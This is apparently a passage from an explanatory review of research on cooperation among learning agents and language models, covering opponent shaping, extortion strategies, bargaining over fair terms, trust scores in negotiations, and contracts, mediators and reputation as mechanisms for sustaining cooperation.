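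The shaper still earned between 3.95 and 3.99 when its partners initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, so the exploitation didn't depend on an unusually trusting partner. The additional information, a summary of the current game, was not enough by itself for an ordinary learner to achieve the same effect.

In the stag hunt, the best outcome for the shaper was also the best for its partner. Without a shaper, 90% of pairs settled on hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags. A purely selfish shaper can therefore benefit its partner when the obstacle is coordination.

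The last row of the table is weaker evidence that selfish shaping leads to cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome in the game, which removed its temptation to defect. The naive learner kept its ordinary payoffs and still learned to cooperate. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, the shaper cooperated and its partner defected at equilibrium.

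### From mutual extortion to cooperation

In all these games, only one side was shaping the other. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied what happens when both can do it. They call an agent learning-aware if it observes a series of games and learns how its moves affect the partner's behaviour in later ones. Their argument has three steps:

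1. A learning-aware agent that meets naive learners gains by extorting them.
2. When two extorters meet and continue to learn, each makes cooperation profitable for the other.
3. In a mixed population, naive learners keep agents away from always-defect, while other learning-aware agents keep them from settling on extortion.

Two copies of the extorter with χ = 3 earn only 1 point each, the payoff for mutual defection, if their strategies stay fixed. Each tries to get three times the other's surplus above that payoff, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. But if one of them occasionally cooperates after mutual defection, it gains an average of 3.25 points each time before play returns to mutual defection, and its partner gains 9.75. The same is true for the other player, so training each on its own payoff leads both to cooperate more. Cooperating raises their payoffs because extortionate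 strategies reciprocate, whereas two untrained learners do not.

This calculation covers only the first move away from defection. Meulemans and colleagues simulated the rest of the process, using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and agents that responded to the previous round. The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners even when they started by always defecting. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. This would explain why M-FOS agents cooperated when researchers gradually replaced their naive partners with other M-FOS agents.

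Groups that mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, even when they started out always defecting, but groups of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. Naive learners change visibly from one game to the next, so an agent can discover that reciprocity makes them more cooperative. Without naive learners, an agent that always defects cannot observe this.

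LOLA provides another test of the argument. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when each predicted a few steps of its partner's learning. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of steps, the agents tried to extort each other and earned little. Looking further ahead strengthened the incentive to shape a naive learner but weakened the pressure from the partner's actual, extortionate policy.

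Meulemans and colleagues then developed COALA-PG, a learning rule for neural networks that doesn't need access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. A naive partner usually learns from a batch of parallel games, so a move in one game can affect how it later plays in all of them. COALA-PG therefore credits a move with the average later return across the batch. M-FOS overweights the current game relative to later ones by a factor equal to the number of parallel games.

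In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, although they had to infer which kind of partner they faced. Agents that had the same network but were trained with the M-FOS rule defected. COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate when Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners.

### Partners that adapt within a game

A mixed group of this kind needs some agents to update quickly while others observe them over several games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether one agent could play both roles. Their agents learn in context, adjusting to a partner's earlier moves during a game without changing their weights. Training changes the weights more slowly, over many games.

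Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategies had random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Games lasted 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as in Meulemans and colleagues' simulations. Agents received no label identifying what kind of partner they had, so they had to work this out from the moves.

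Weis and colleagues tested A2C, a standard policy-gradient training method, and predictive policy improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game. The PPI agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours moves with higher simulated returns. The network then learns from the resulting games. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

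To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages:

1. **Adapting to strangers.** They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and move toward the best reply.
2. **Extorting the adapter.** They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to steer the frozen agent into unequal cooperation.
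3. **Pairing the extorters.** They trained two of these new agents against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a game, and updates to their weights then made both more cooperative from the start.
4. **Combining the partners.** They trained agents against both fixed strategies and other learning agents, which produced cooperation without separate stages.

The evidence for extortion is clearer with PPI than with A2C because the PPI extorter used a fairly regular strategy. It is also weaker, because that extorter earned only about 0.9 points a round, which was more than its partner earned but less than the 1 point that mutual cooperation would have brought. The A2C agent earned about 1.25, but its irregular play suggested that it had found a complicated way to exploit this particular partner. In the third stage, pairs of A2C agents moved toward cooperation at first,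 but some later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

Weis and colleagues then removed two conditions separately. Agents that trained only with another learning agent ended in mutual defection. Agents in the mixed pool also ended in mutual defection when they received the exact probabilities of each fixed strategy and a label for other learners.

The effect of the labels supports the proposed explanation. An agent that knows its partner's fixed strategy can choose the best reply immediately, and it can use a separate policy when its partner is labeled a learner. It no longer needs to respond to evidence during the game, so its partner has less to gain from shaping those responses. The two learners are then in much the same position as an ordinary naive pair.

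The test without fixed partners is harder to interpret for PPI. Weis and colleagues normally pretrained the PPI network on games between random strategies that responded to the previous round, but for this test they pretrained it on random moves. The agents therefore lacked early experience of responsive partners as well as the later mixed training. The A2C agents, which had no such pretraining, also defected.

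These results may explain why Piche and colleagues' language models still became greedy when they played against earlier versions of themselves. Those versions may all behave much alike, so playing against them need not teach an agent to infer and respond to many different strategies. The varied learning rates that helped Wolfe and Plotkin's learners didn't require any agent to identify its partner either.

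Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate through the same process, because they learn in context and their training exposes them to many kinds of behaviour. Their agents, though, were small recurrent networks trained only on the prisoner's dilemma. A language model might also recognise a partner from its name or writing style, which would have the same effect as the labels that prevented cooperation. Weis and colleagues compared a full range of random strategies with none, so their tests don't show how varied the partners need to be.

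### Other games and unequal players

Meulemans and colleagues found some evidence that the argument extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In CleanUp-lite, two agents move around a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks. Dirt builds up in the river and slows the growth of new apples, and once there are three patches of dirt, no new apples grow. Either agent can clean the river, leave the work to the other, or "zap" its partner, freezing it for five steps.

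COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because the river was cleaner and the agents zapped each other less. When COALA-PG agents trained with both naive learners and one another, they shared the cleaning more equally and earned more than pairs trained by the other methods. Cooperation in this game takes a sequence of movements rather than one choice, so the result goes beyond those from the prisoner's dilemma.

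Other games lack conditions the argument needs. Matching pennies has no shared benefit that mutual pressure could lead to. In Chicken, a shaper profits by convincing its partner that it will go straight. If two shapers both try this, they could crash, which is worse for each than giving way. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired their shaper with a naive learner in both games, so their results don't show what two shapers would do.

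Even where extortion works, the gain from it varies and can be small. With Trust-and-Split's average payoffs, an extorter with χ = 3 would earn 51.5 points a round from a fully cooperative partner, compared with 50 from mutual cooperation. The partner would earn 35.5.

A player who gets more than the other when both defect can demand more. Suppose Rose gets 2.5 points instead of 1 when she and Bill both defect, while all the other payoffs remain 5, 3 and 0. To make cooperating worthwhile for Rose, Bill has to cooperate in more than five sixths of rounds, so he can't extort more than 3.33 points a round. Rose has to leave Bill only a little more than 1 point, and can earn up to 4.33. The prisoner's dilemmas in Meulemans and colleagues' and Weis and colleagues' experiments had identical payoffs for both players. If one player can demand more, mutual pressure might still produce cooperation,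 but not necessarily equal shares.

### When one side refuses to adapt

Extortion turns into cooperation only if both players keep learning. In Weis and colleagues' second stage, only the new agent's weights could change, and it kept extorting the frozen agent. A deployed language model with fixed weights is in a similar position to the frozen agent if it adjusts to its partner within a conversation. Others can exploit the way it adjusts, and its weights don't change to correct the weakness.

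An agent can therefore gain by refusing to adapt if its partner gives in. The table compares a fixed extorter with χ = 3 to an agent that keeps learning, assuming that two learning agents reach full cooperation. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Partner adapts | Partner stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Adapt** | 3, 3 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| **Stay fixed** | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

The choice of whether to adapt is a game of Chicken. Each player would like to be the only one that stays fixed, but if both do, they get the payoff of mutual defection. A mixed population makes cooperation likely when developers keep training all their agents, but a developer may still do better by stopping training early.

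Refusing to give in to extortion can also protect a player. If an extorter meets a partner that always plays tit-for-tat, both average a payoff of 1 for any χ above 1. The extorter can get 3 only by lowering χ to 1 and starting with cooperation. An extorter that knows this should offer fair terms, but one that lowers χ gradually will see no improvement in its long-run average until χ reaches 1. *Outlearning extortioners* argues more generally that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

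People seem to give in more readily when they know resistance is useless. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against extortionate and generous computer programs. When the games were long enough and the players knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

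Prompted language models differ in whether they give in to extortion. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) paired five open models with extortionate and generous programs for 30 rounds, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two instruction-tuned models cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous partners, and Llama 3.1 even cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. The three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, mostly ended up near mutual defection with extorters.

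That resistance may not have been strategic. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often calculated the expected payoffs for a single round and defected because defection had the higher one, which would also make it a poor partner for a generous player. After Jung and colleagues reminded the model that maximising its payoff in one round might not maximise its total, the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. It cooperated more steadily with the generous programs, while its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed.

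## When agents would cooperate but disagree on the terms

Refusing an extortionate offer can make sense, but two players can also reject each other's offers when both are fair. The standard prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, while many exchanges have several, and each side prefers a different one. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call such games bargaining problems in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

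Their simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Suppose that every week Bill and Rose each buy a ticket for one of two concerts, without knowing which the other will choose. They enjoy themselves only if they go to the same concert. Bill's payoff is listed first.

| | Rose chooses Bach | Rose chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bill chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

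Neither player has a reason to defect. If both are going to the Bach concert and Rose switches, she gets 0 instead of 1. Meeting at either concert is an equilibrium, and by the folk theorem so is any mixture of the two over many weeks, if the players are patient enough. They still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

### Different ideas of a fair split

The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs (d₁, d₂) that the players receive if they fail to agree, which is (0, 0) here. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a pair of payoffs (v₁, v₂):

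- The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂).
- The *egalitarian solution* maximises the smaller of the two gains, choosing among outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other.
- The *utilitarian solution* maximises the sum, v₁ + v₂.

If Bill and Rose meet at the Bach concert in a fraction t of weeks and at the Stravinsky concert in the rest, Bill averages 2 + 2t and Rose averages 2 − t. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, 4 + 2t − 2t², which is highest at t = ½. The egalitarian solution maximizes the smaller gain. Rose never gains more than Bill, so this solution is t = 0, where her gain is highest. The utilitarian solution maximizes the sum, 4 + t, which is highest at t = 1.

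| Solution | Weeks at the Bach concert | Bill's average | Rose's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | All | 4 | 1 |
| Nash | Half | 3 | 1.5 |
| Egalitarian | None | 2 | 2 |

All three rules are impartial, meaning each would give the same answer if the players' names were swapped. Impartiality is usually enough to settle the terms in a symmetric game, because the players can take turns or toss a coin, but this game is asymmetric.

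Each rule has an advantage. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs. If Bill's payoffs were halved, the pair would still alternate between concerts under the Nash solution, while the egalitarian solution would change from Stravinsky every week to alternation. But under the egalitarian solution, unlike the Nash solution, nobody loses when there is more to share. The utilitarian solution produces the highest total payoff, but without regard to who receives it.

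The disagreement point can matter as much as the rule. If Rose could get 1 by going out without Bill, the Nash solution would move to Stravinsky every week, since the Bach concert would no longer give her more than going out alone.

### Punishment between fair-minded agents

Suppose Bill follows the utilitarian rule and Rose the egalitarian one. Bill goes to hear Bach, Rose goes to hear Stravinsky, and each sees the other break what they consider the fair arrangement. Each can punish the other most severely by continuing to make the same choice, which limits Rose to a payoff of at most 1 and Bill to at most 2. As long as both do so, both get 0.

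If Bill and Rose exchanged rules, they would still get 0 each, because Bill would choose Stravinsky for Rose's sake and Rose would choose Bach for Bill's sake. Their failure to coordinate looks like greed only because each rule happens to favour the player who follows it.

Stastny and colleagues prove that such a conflict can last forever in a broad class of repeated games. They consider two welfare rules that select incompatible equilibria. Each player follows its own rule until the other departs from it, then switches permanently to the harshest available punishment. Each strategy works perfectly with a partner that follows the same rule. When the players follow different rules, one punishes the other's first departure, the other treats that punishment as a departure and punishes in turn, and from some round onwards neither gets more than its minimax payoff.

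The proof uses punishments as unforgiving as grim trigger, but forgiveness alone wouldn't solve the problem. If Bill and Rose both stopped punishing after a few weeks, Bill would go back to choosing Bach and Rose to choosing Stravinsky, and each would see the other's choice as a new offence.

### Agents trained separately

Agents that train together can settle on a shared arrangement by chance, so disagreement over terms may appear only when they meet agents trained separately. Stastny and colleagues therefore compared self-play, between agents from the same training run, with cross-play, between agents from different runs.

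Some agents learned with LOLA, which takes the partner's learning into account. Others used approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which trains one policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and another to punish, and switches to the punishing policy when it detects a defection. Some amTFT agents maximised the sum of payoffs, while others maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

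In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents cooperated in both self-play and cross-play. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives average payoffs for the concert game over 40 training runs.

| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximising the sum | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
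| amTFT, both averse to inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

LOLA agents lost about half their payoff when they met partners from other training runs. Nearly every run had settled close to (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), which are the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian solutions respectively, even though nobody had given the agents a welfare rule. An agent used to one of these outcomes then met partners used to another.

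In this game, amTFT agents with different rules always failed because amTFT had no way to respond to a partner that followed another rule. They didn't punish each other, since amTFT didn't classify the partner's choice as defection.

Agents did punish each other in a more complicated game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They can take a Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and one of them benefits more from it. A Disagreement coin goes to the agent of the same colour. Taking every Cooperation coin maximises the sum of payoffs. An agent averse to inequality also expects the disadvantaged player to take some Disagreement coins as compensation. The other amTFT agents treated some of this compensation as defection and punished it.

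In this game, amTFT agents did only slightly worse in cross-play when they shared a rule, but much worse when they didn't. The LOLA runs are less informative because the agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour in nearly all of them, which left few differences to compare.

### Accepting more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable welfare rules instead of one. When its partner makes an unexpected move, the agent checks whether the partner is following a different rule. If so, the agent picks a rule again at random from its own set. It punishes only if the move looks like real defection. In their experiments with the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

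The earlier draft shows a downside of this flexibility. Its agents announce their sets of rules and pick at random from the rules they share. If they share none, each uses the rule it prefers.

| | Rose accepts only equality | Rose accepts both rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill accepts only the highest sum** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Bill accepts both rules** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If Rose is flexible, Bill gains by insisting on his own rule, and vice versa. This is another game of Chicken, like the choice between adapting and staying fixed when faced with extortion. With these payoffs, insisting is worthwhile for either player only if the other has less than a one-third chance of insisting too.

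Better communication can't remove this trade-off. Suppose the egalitarian arrangement is an equilibrium and Rose's strategy enforces it. If her strategy let Bill get more than 2 by insisting on the highest sum, it would be exploitable, because he would have a reason to abandon the arrangement even when both had accepted it.

An agent can limit its losses by accepting only rules that an impartial person could defend. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two efficient equilibria, with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but it has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality, so no impartial rule would select it. A flexible agent can therefore refuse it while remaining open to reasonable alternatives.

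The amTFT agents needed to know each other's rewards, both during and after training. Without this information, an agent can't easily tell a partner with a different idea of fairness from one that misstates its payoffs to get a better deal.

### Equal shares as a default

Agents might avoid the conflict if they all defaulted to equal shares of a resource, as language models sometimes do, though equal shares don't always bring equal gains. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that negotiating models asked for identical quantities of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. But 48.8% of these equal splits coincided with outcomes the pair could have improved on, because the agents' projects needed different amounts.

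Comparing gains can also mislead agents. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and receives five extra years whatever happens. An agent trained to dislike inequality may defect to narrow this gap, even though its partner has always cooperated. To correct this, the paper proposes comparing each agent's payoff with its own best and worst possible results before comparing the two agents.

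Agents may also drop a preference for equal treatment when they would gain enough by doing so. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two language models acted alike when they valued the goods similarly, but switched abruptly to selfish play once their valuations differed greatly.

### Agents that haggle

Agents could also reach terms without having any idea of fairness. *infra bayesian haggling*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes learners that begin with ambitious demands and give them up as they fail. Each agent has a finite set of hypotheses about how its partner behaves, and repeats five steps:

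1. It discards the hypotheses that its experience has ruled out.
2. Among the rest, it finds those that promise the highest payoff.
3. It picks one of these at random, according to its initial beliefs.
4. It works out the best way to play if that hypothesis is true.
5. It plays this way until the hypothesis proves false, then starts again.

A hypothesis can leave part of the partner's behaviour unspecified, in which case the agent judges the hypothesis by the worst payoff it allows. This "infra-Bayesian" part of the model lets an agent learn about a partner too complex for it to predict fully.

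In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent starts by testing the hypothesis that it can exploit the other. When that fails, it tries hypotheses that predict lower rewards. Eventually, each may try a "password", a sequence of moves after which it expects its partner to cooperate for as long as it does so itself. If both complete their passwords at the same time, each sees the cooperation it expected, so they go on cooperating.

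The terms depend on how quickly each agent lowers its demands. In the concert game, Bill would start by demanding 4 and Rose 2, but any pair of averages they can achieve must satisfy v₁ + 2v₂ ≤ 6. If, as a simplification, their demands fall smoothly, they become compatible at the following points:

| How demands fall | Bill | Rose |
|---|---|---|
| By the same percentage | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| By the same number of points | 3.33 | 1.33 |
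| Rose's by twice as many points as Bill's | 3.60 | 1.20 |

The first row matches the Nash solution only by coincidence. An agent whose initial beliefs contain more ambitious hypotheses concedes more slowly and gets better terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one agent gives up its ambitions much sooner than the other, both will probably defect.

The post proves that a patient agent does at least as well as any of its hypotheses guarantees, if that hypothesis is true. It only conjectures that when two such agents meet, either they reach an outcome close to one that can't be improved for both, or one of them gets only its minimax payoff while the other plays its best reply.

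Even this conjecture relies on strong assumptions. The learning rule has to be optimistic, always testing the most rewarding hypothesis that remains, which the post names as the main obstacle to a more general theory. The hypotheses can't include probabilities, and an agent must be able to recover from any move, which rules out a grim-trigger partner. Both agents also need enough password hypotheses of different lengths to have a good chance of finishing at the same time. They stay with the agreement because they eventually stop experimenting. If they kept testing for something better, they could disprove the hypotheses that their partner's cooperation depended on.

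Haggling works less well with three players. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each demand 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their demands are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both demand 2, they each get 2 and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. If all three start at 3 and lower their demands together, Alice and Bob will settle at 2, although all three would do better with (3, 3, 1).

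### Trust without agreement

Agents in larger groups have to work out whom to trust as well as what to accept. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that solved the first problem would also solve the second.

Five parties negotiated over a project with five issues. Each issue had four options, making 1,024 possible packages. Each party had a private score for every option and a private minimum it would accept. One party secretly wanted the negotiations to fail. The parties took turns proposing a package, and a deal needed four of the five votes, so the four honest parties could pass one without the saboteur. Every game had 7 to 10 packages that met all the honest parties' minimums, and the parties had up to 15 rounds to find one.

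The same parties played 20 different games, and the researchers repeated the sequence ten times. After each game, the agents gave each partner a trust score between 0 and 1. These scores were the only information the agents carried into the next game. Some agents received only the scores, while others also received guidance on how to use them. The researchers compared three ways of calculating trust, including a free-form method in which the model chose its own criteria.

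The saboteur counted as detected if an honest agent trusted it less than every other party. In groups with two hard bargainers, honest agents detected it in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. This had much less effect on how often they reached a deal. The table shows agreement rates with free-form trust.

| Model and number of hard bargainers | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
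|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, one | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Trust scores alone didn't significantly raise agreement under any of the three methods. To find out whether guidance improved the scores or the way agents used them, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had produced. In groups with one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the method. Nearly all the benefit of guidance therefore came from better use of the scores. With two hard bargainers, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

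The guidance needed accurate scores to work. Agreement didn't significantly improve when the researchers fixed every score at 0.5 or replaced them with random numbers.

In many failed games, an honest party proposed a package that met every honest party's minimum, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. When games included two hard bargainers and trust scores, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failures and up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it almost never recognised that the saboteur's certain rejection made its own vote decisive. One hard bargainer turned down a package worth 77 points because it hoped for one worth 92.

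The researchers instructed the hard bargainers to hold out for more than their minimum, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would do this unprompted. The result also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, both with reasoning switched on, reached agreement in about 95% of games without trust scores, so there was little room for improvement. None of the models had been trained to use trust.

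### Telling failed agreement from defection in a log

Defection and failed agreement can leave the same record of low payoffs and repeated retaliation. A researcher who knows the payoffs can separate them by asking the following questions about a log:

1. **Was there a deal to reach?** If no available outcome gave both sides more than the disagreement point, walking away was reasonable.
2. **Which move came first?** Later moves may only be punishment, so the first departure from joint play is the most informative.
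3. **Did that move pay at the partner's expense?** Keeping the money in a trust game does. Choosing the other concert doesn't, because both players get 0.
4. **Does the agent's play fit an impartial rule?** Taking a Disagreement coin pays the agent that takes it, but an agent seeking equality stops once the payoffs are level. A greedy agent carries on.
5. **Does the agent keep to the same rule when the roles are reversed?** One that appeals to the highest total when this favours it, and to equality when it doesn't, is using fairness as an excuse.

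In negotiations with votes, the researcher should also count how often agents rejected packages that met their own minimum, and how often packages acceptable to every honest party failed. A high count suggests that the agents failed to agree on terms, although a saboteur can imitate a hard bargainer. The researcher can't infer much from one rejection, but a party that rejects every package, even those that give it almost everything it claims to want, probably doesn't want a deal.

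If the log doesn't show why two agents failed to cooperate, new games can, starting with each agent paired with a copy of itself. The amTFT agents with incompatible rules earned nothing together but did well with their own copies, whereas Piche and colleagues' greedy language models did badly with theirs.

The researcher can also replace one agent with a version that accepts the other's terms and check whether the replaced agent's payoff rises. In the concert game, giving in raises Rose's payoff from 0 to 1, or Bill's from 0 to 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0. Giving in to an extorter also raises a player's payoff, so this test doesn't rule out extortion, but an extorter would demand the larger share in either role.

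## Contracts, mediators, reputation and shared rewards

Agents can break terms they have agreed on. Opponent shaping deals with this by changing how agents learn. The alternative is to change what they gain by defecting, so that even a naive learner does better by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language models: contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated play with the same partner.

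Tewolde and colleagues point out that defecting still brings a higher reward under some familiar arrangements: letting players talk before a single round, letting one commit to a move first, or having a third party recommend moves to both.

### How large a payment has to be

Suppose Bill and Rose play the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 under a contract that makes anyone who defects give the other x points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

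| Payment x | Both cooperate | Cooperating alone | Defecting alone | Both defect | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperating is always better |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 − x and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better if the payment x is above 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns x and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if x is above 1. A payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better action whatever the partner does, and two cooperators never have to pay it. A naive learner would then learn to cooperate even with a partner that ignores its moves. A payment between 1 and 2 only turns the game into Chicken, where defecting against a cooperator still earns more than cooperating.

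The payment must be larger if the enforcer makes mistakes. If it charges defectors with probability p and wrongly charges cooperators with probability e, the payment x must exceed 2/(p − e). The payment must be above 2.5 if the enforcer is right 90% of the time about both defectors and cooperators, and above 10 if it is right 60% of the time.

Contracts also require payoffs that one player can transfer to another, which isn't always possible. If Bill gives Rose something he is attached to, she may value it less than he did. Both players must accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

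A contract can prevent defection and still be unfair. Bill could offer one that fines defection and also charges Rose 1.9 points a round. If both cooperated, she would earn 1.1 and he would earn 4.9, so she would still do better by signing than under mutual defection.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that announces a plan in advance and moves for any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows Bill's payoffs under this plan.

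| | Rose delegates | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Bill cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Bill defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never earns Bill less than his other choices, and it earns him more if Rose delegates too. A mediator requires no payments, so it can work where contracts can't. But the players have to give up control of their moves and trust the mediator to follow its plan. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because neither player gains by delegating alone.

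The mediator's plan matters as much as its honesty. If the mediator also cooperated on behalf of a player who was the only one to delegate, the other player could defect and earn 5, and the original dilemma would return.

### Reputation among strangers

Reputation leaves the payoffs of each round unchanged but affects how later partners treat a defector. Suppose players meet someone new every round, cooperate by default and defect against anyone they know to have defected. If each later partner knows with probability v, a player who always defects averages 5 − 4v points a round after the first. Cooperation is worth keeping if

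vδ ≥ 0.5.

If everyone knows, the threshold for δ is 0.5, the same as for grim trigger between two fixed partners. At δ = 0.8, at least 62.5% of later partners have to know.

Punishing a defector can damage the punisher's reputation. If Rose refuses to swap with Bill because he cheated someone else, her record now shows a defection. Her next partner would have to see Bill's record too to know that her refusal was justified. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions of reputation, one that showed only the partner's past games and one that also showed the records of that partner's past opponents.

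### Comparing the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested the mechanisms in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Undercutting therefore pays until both charge 2.
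- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally.
- **Trust game.** The players move simultaneously. Both get 10 if the trustor invests and the trustee shares, and 4 if neither does. If the trustor invests and the trustee keeps everything, they get 0 and 20.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues prompted each model to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models three times for contracts, mediators and repetition. The repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and the models could see the previous three rounds.

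For contracts and mediators, each model proposed a design, and the players then voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

In a single round without any mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0 matches the payoff when everyone defects, and a score of 1 matches the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores measure payoffs, not how often the models cooperated. The scores for individual games are calculated from Tewolde and colleagues' average payoffs.

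| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
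| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the large differences must come from how the models used the mechanisms. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each one.

Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was often enough. Once everyone had signed it, the best move was easy to see. Mediators did worse mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when the mediator was well designed. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

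The models designed better contracts for some games than for others. Their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, every model except Claude succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. This may be because the trust game needs a larger payment. Half a point is enough in the public goods game and 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma, but a trustee in the trust game gains 10 points by keeping everything.

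A contract could also leave a cooperative model worse off than if everyone had defected. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points and Qwen 1.78. Each would have scored 1 if everyone had defected and 1.5 if everyone had cooperated. Claude's average varied widely between repetitions, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### When partners change

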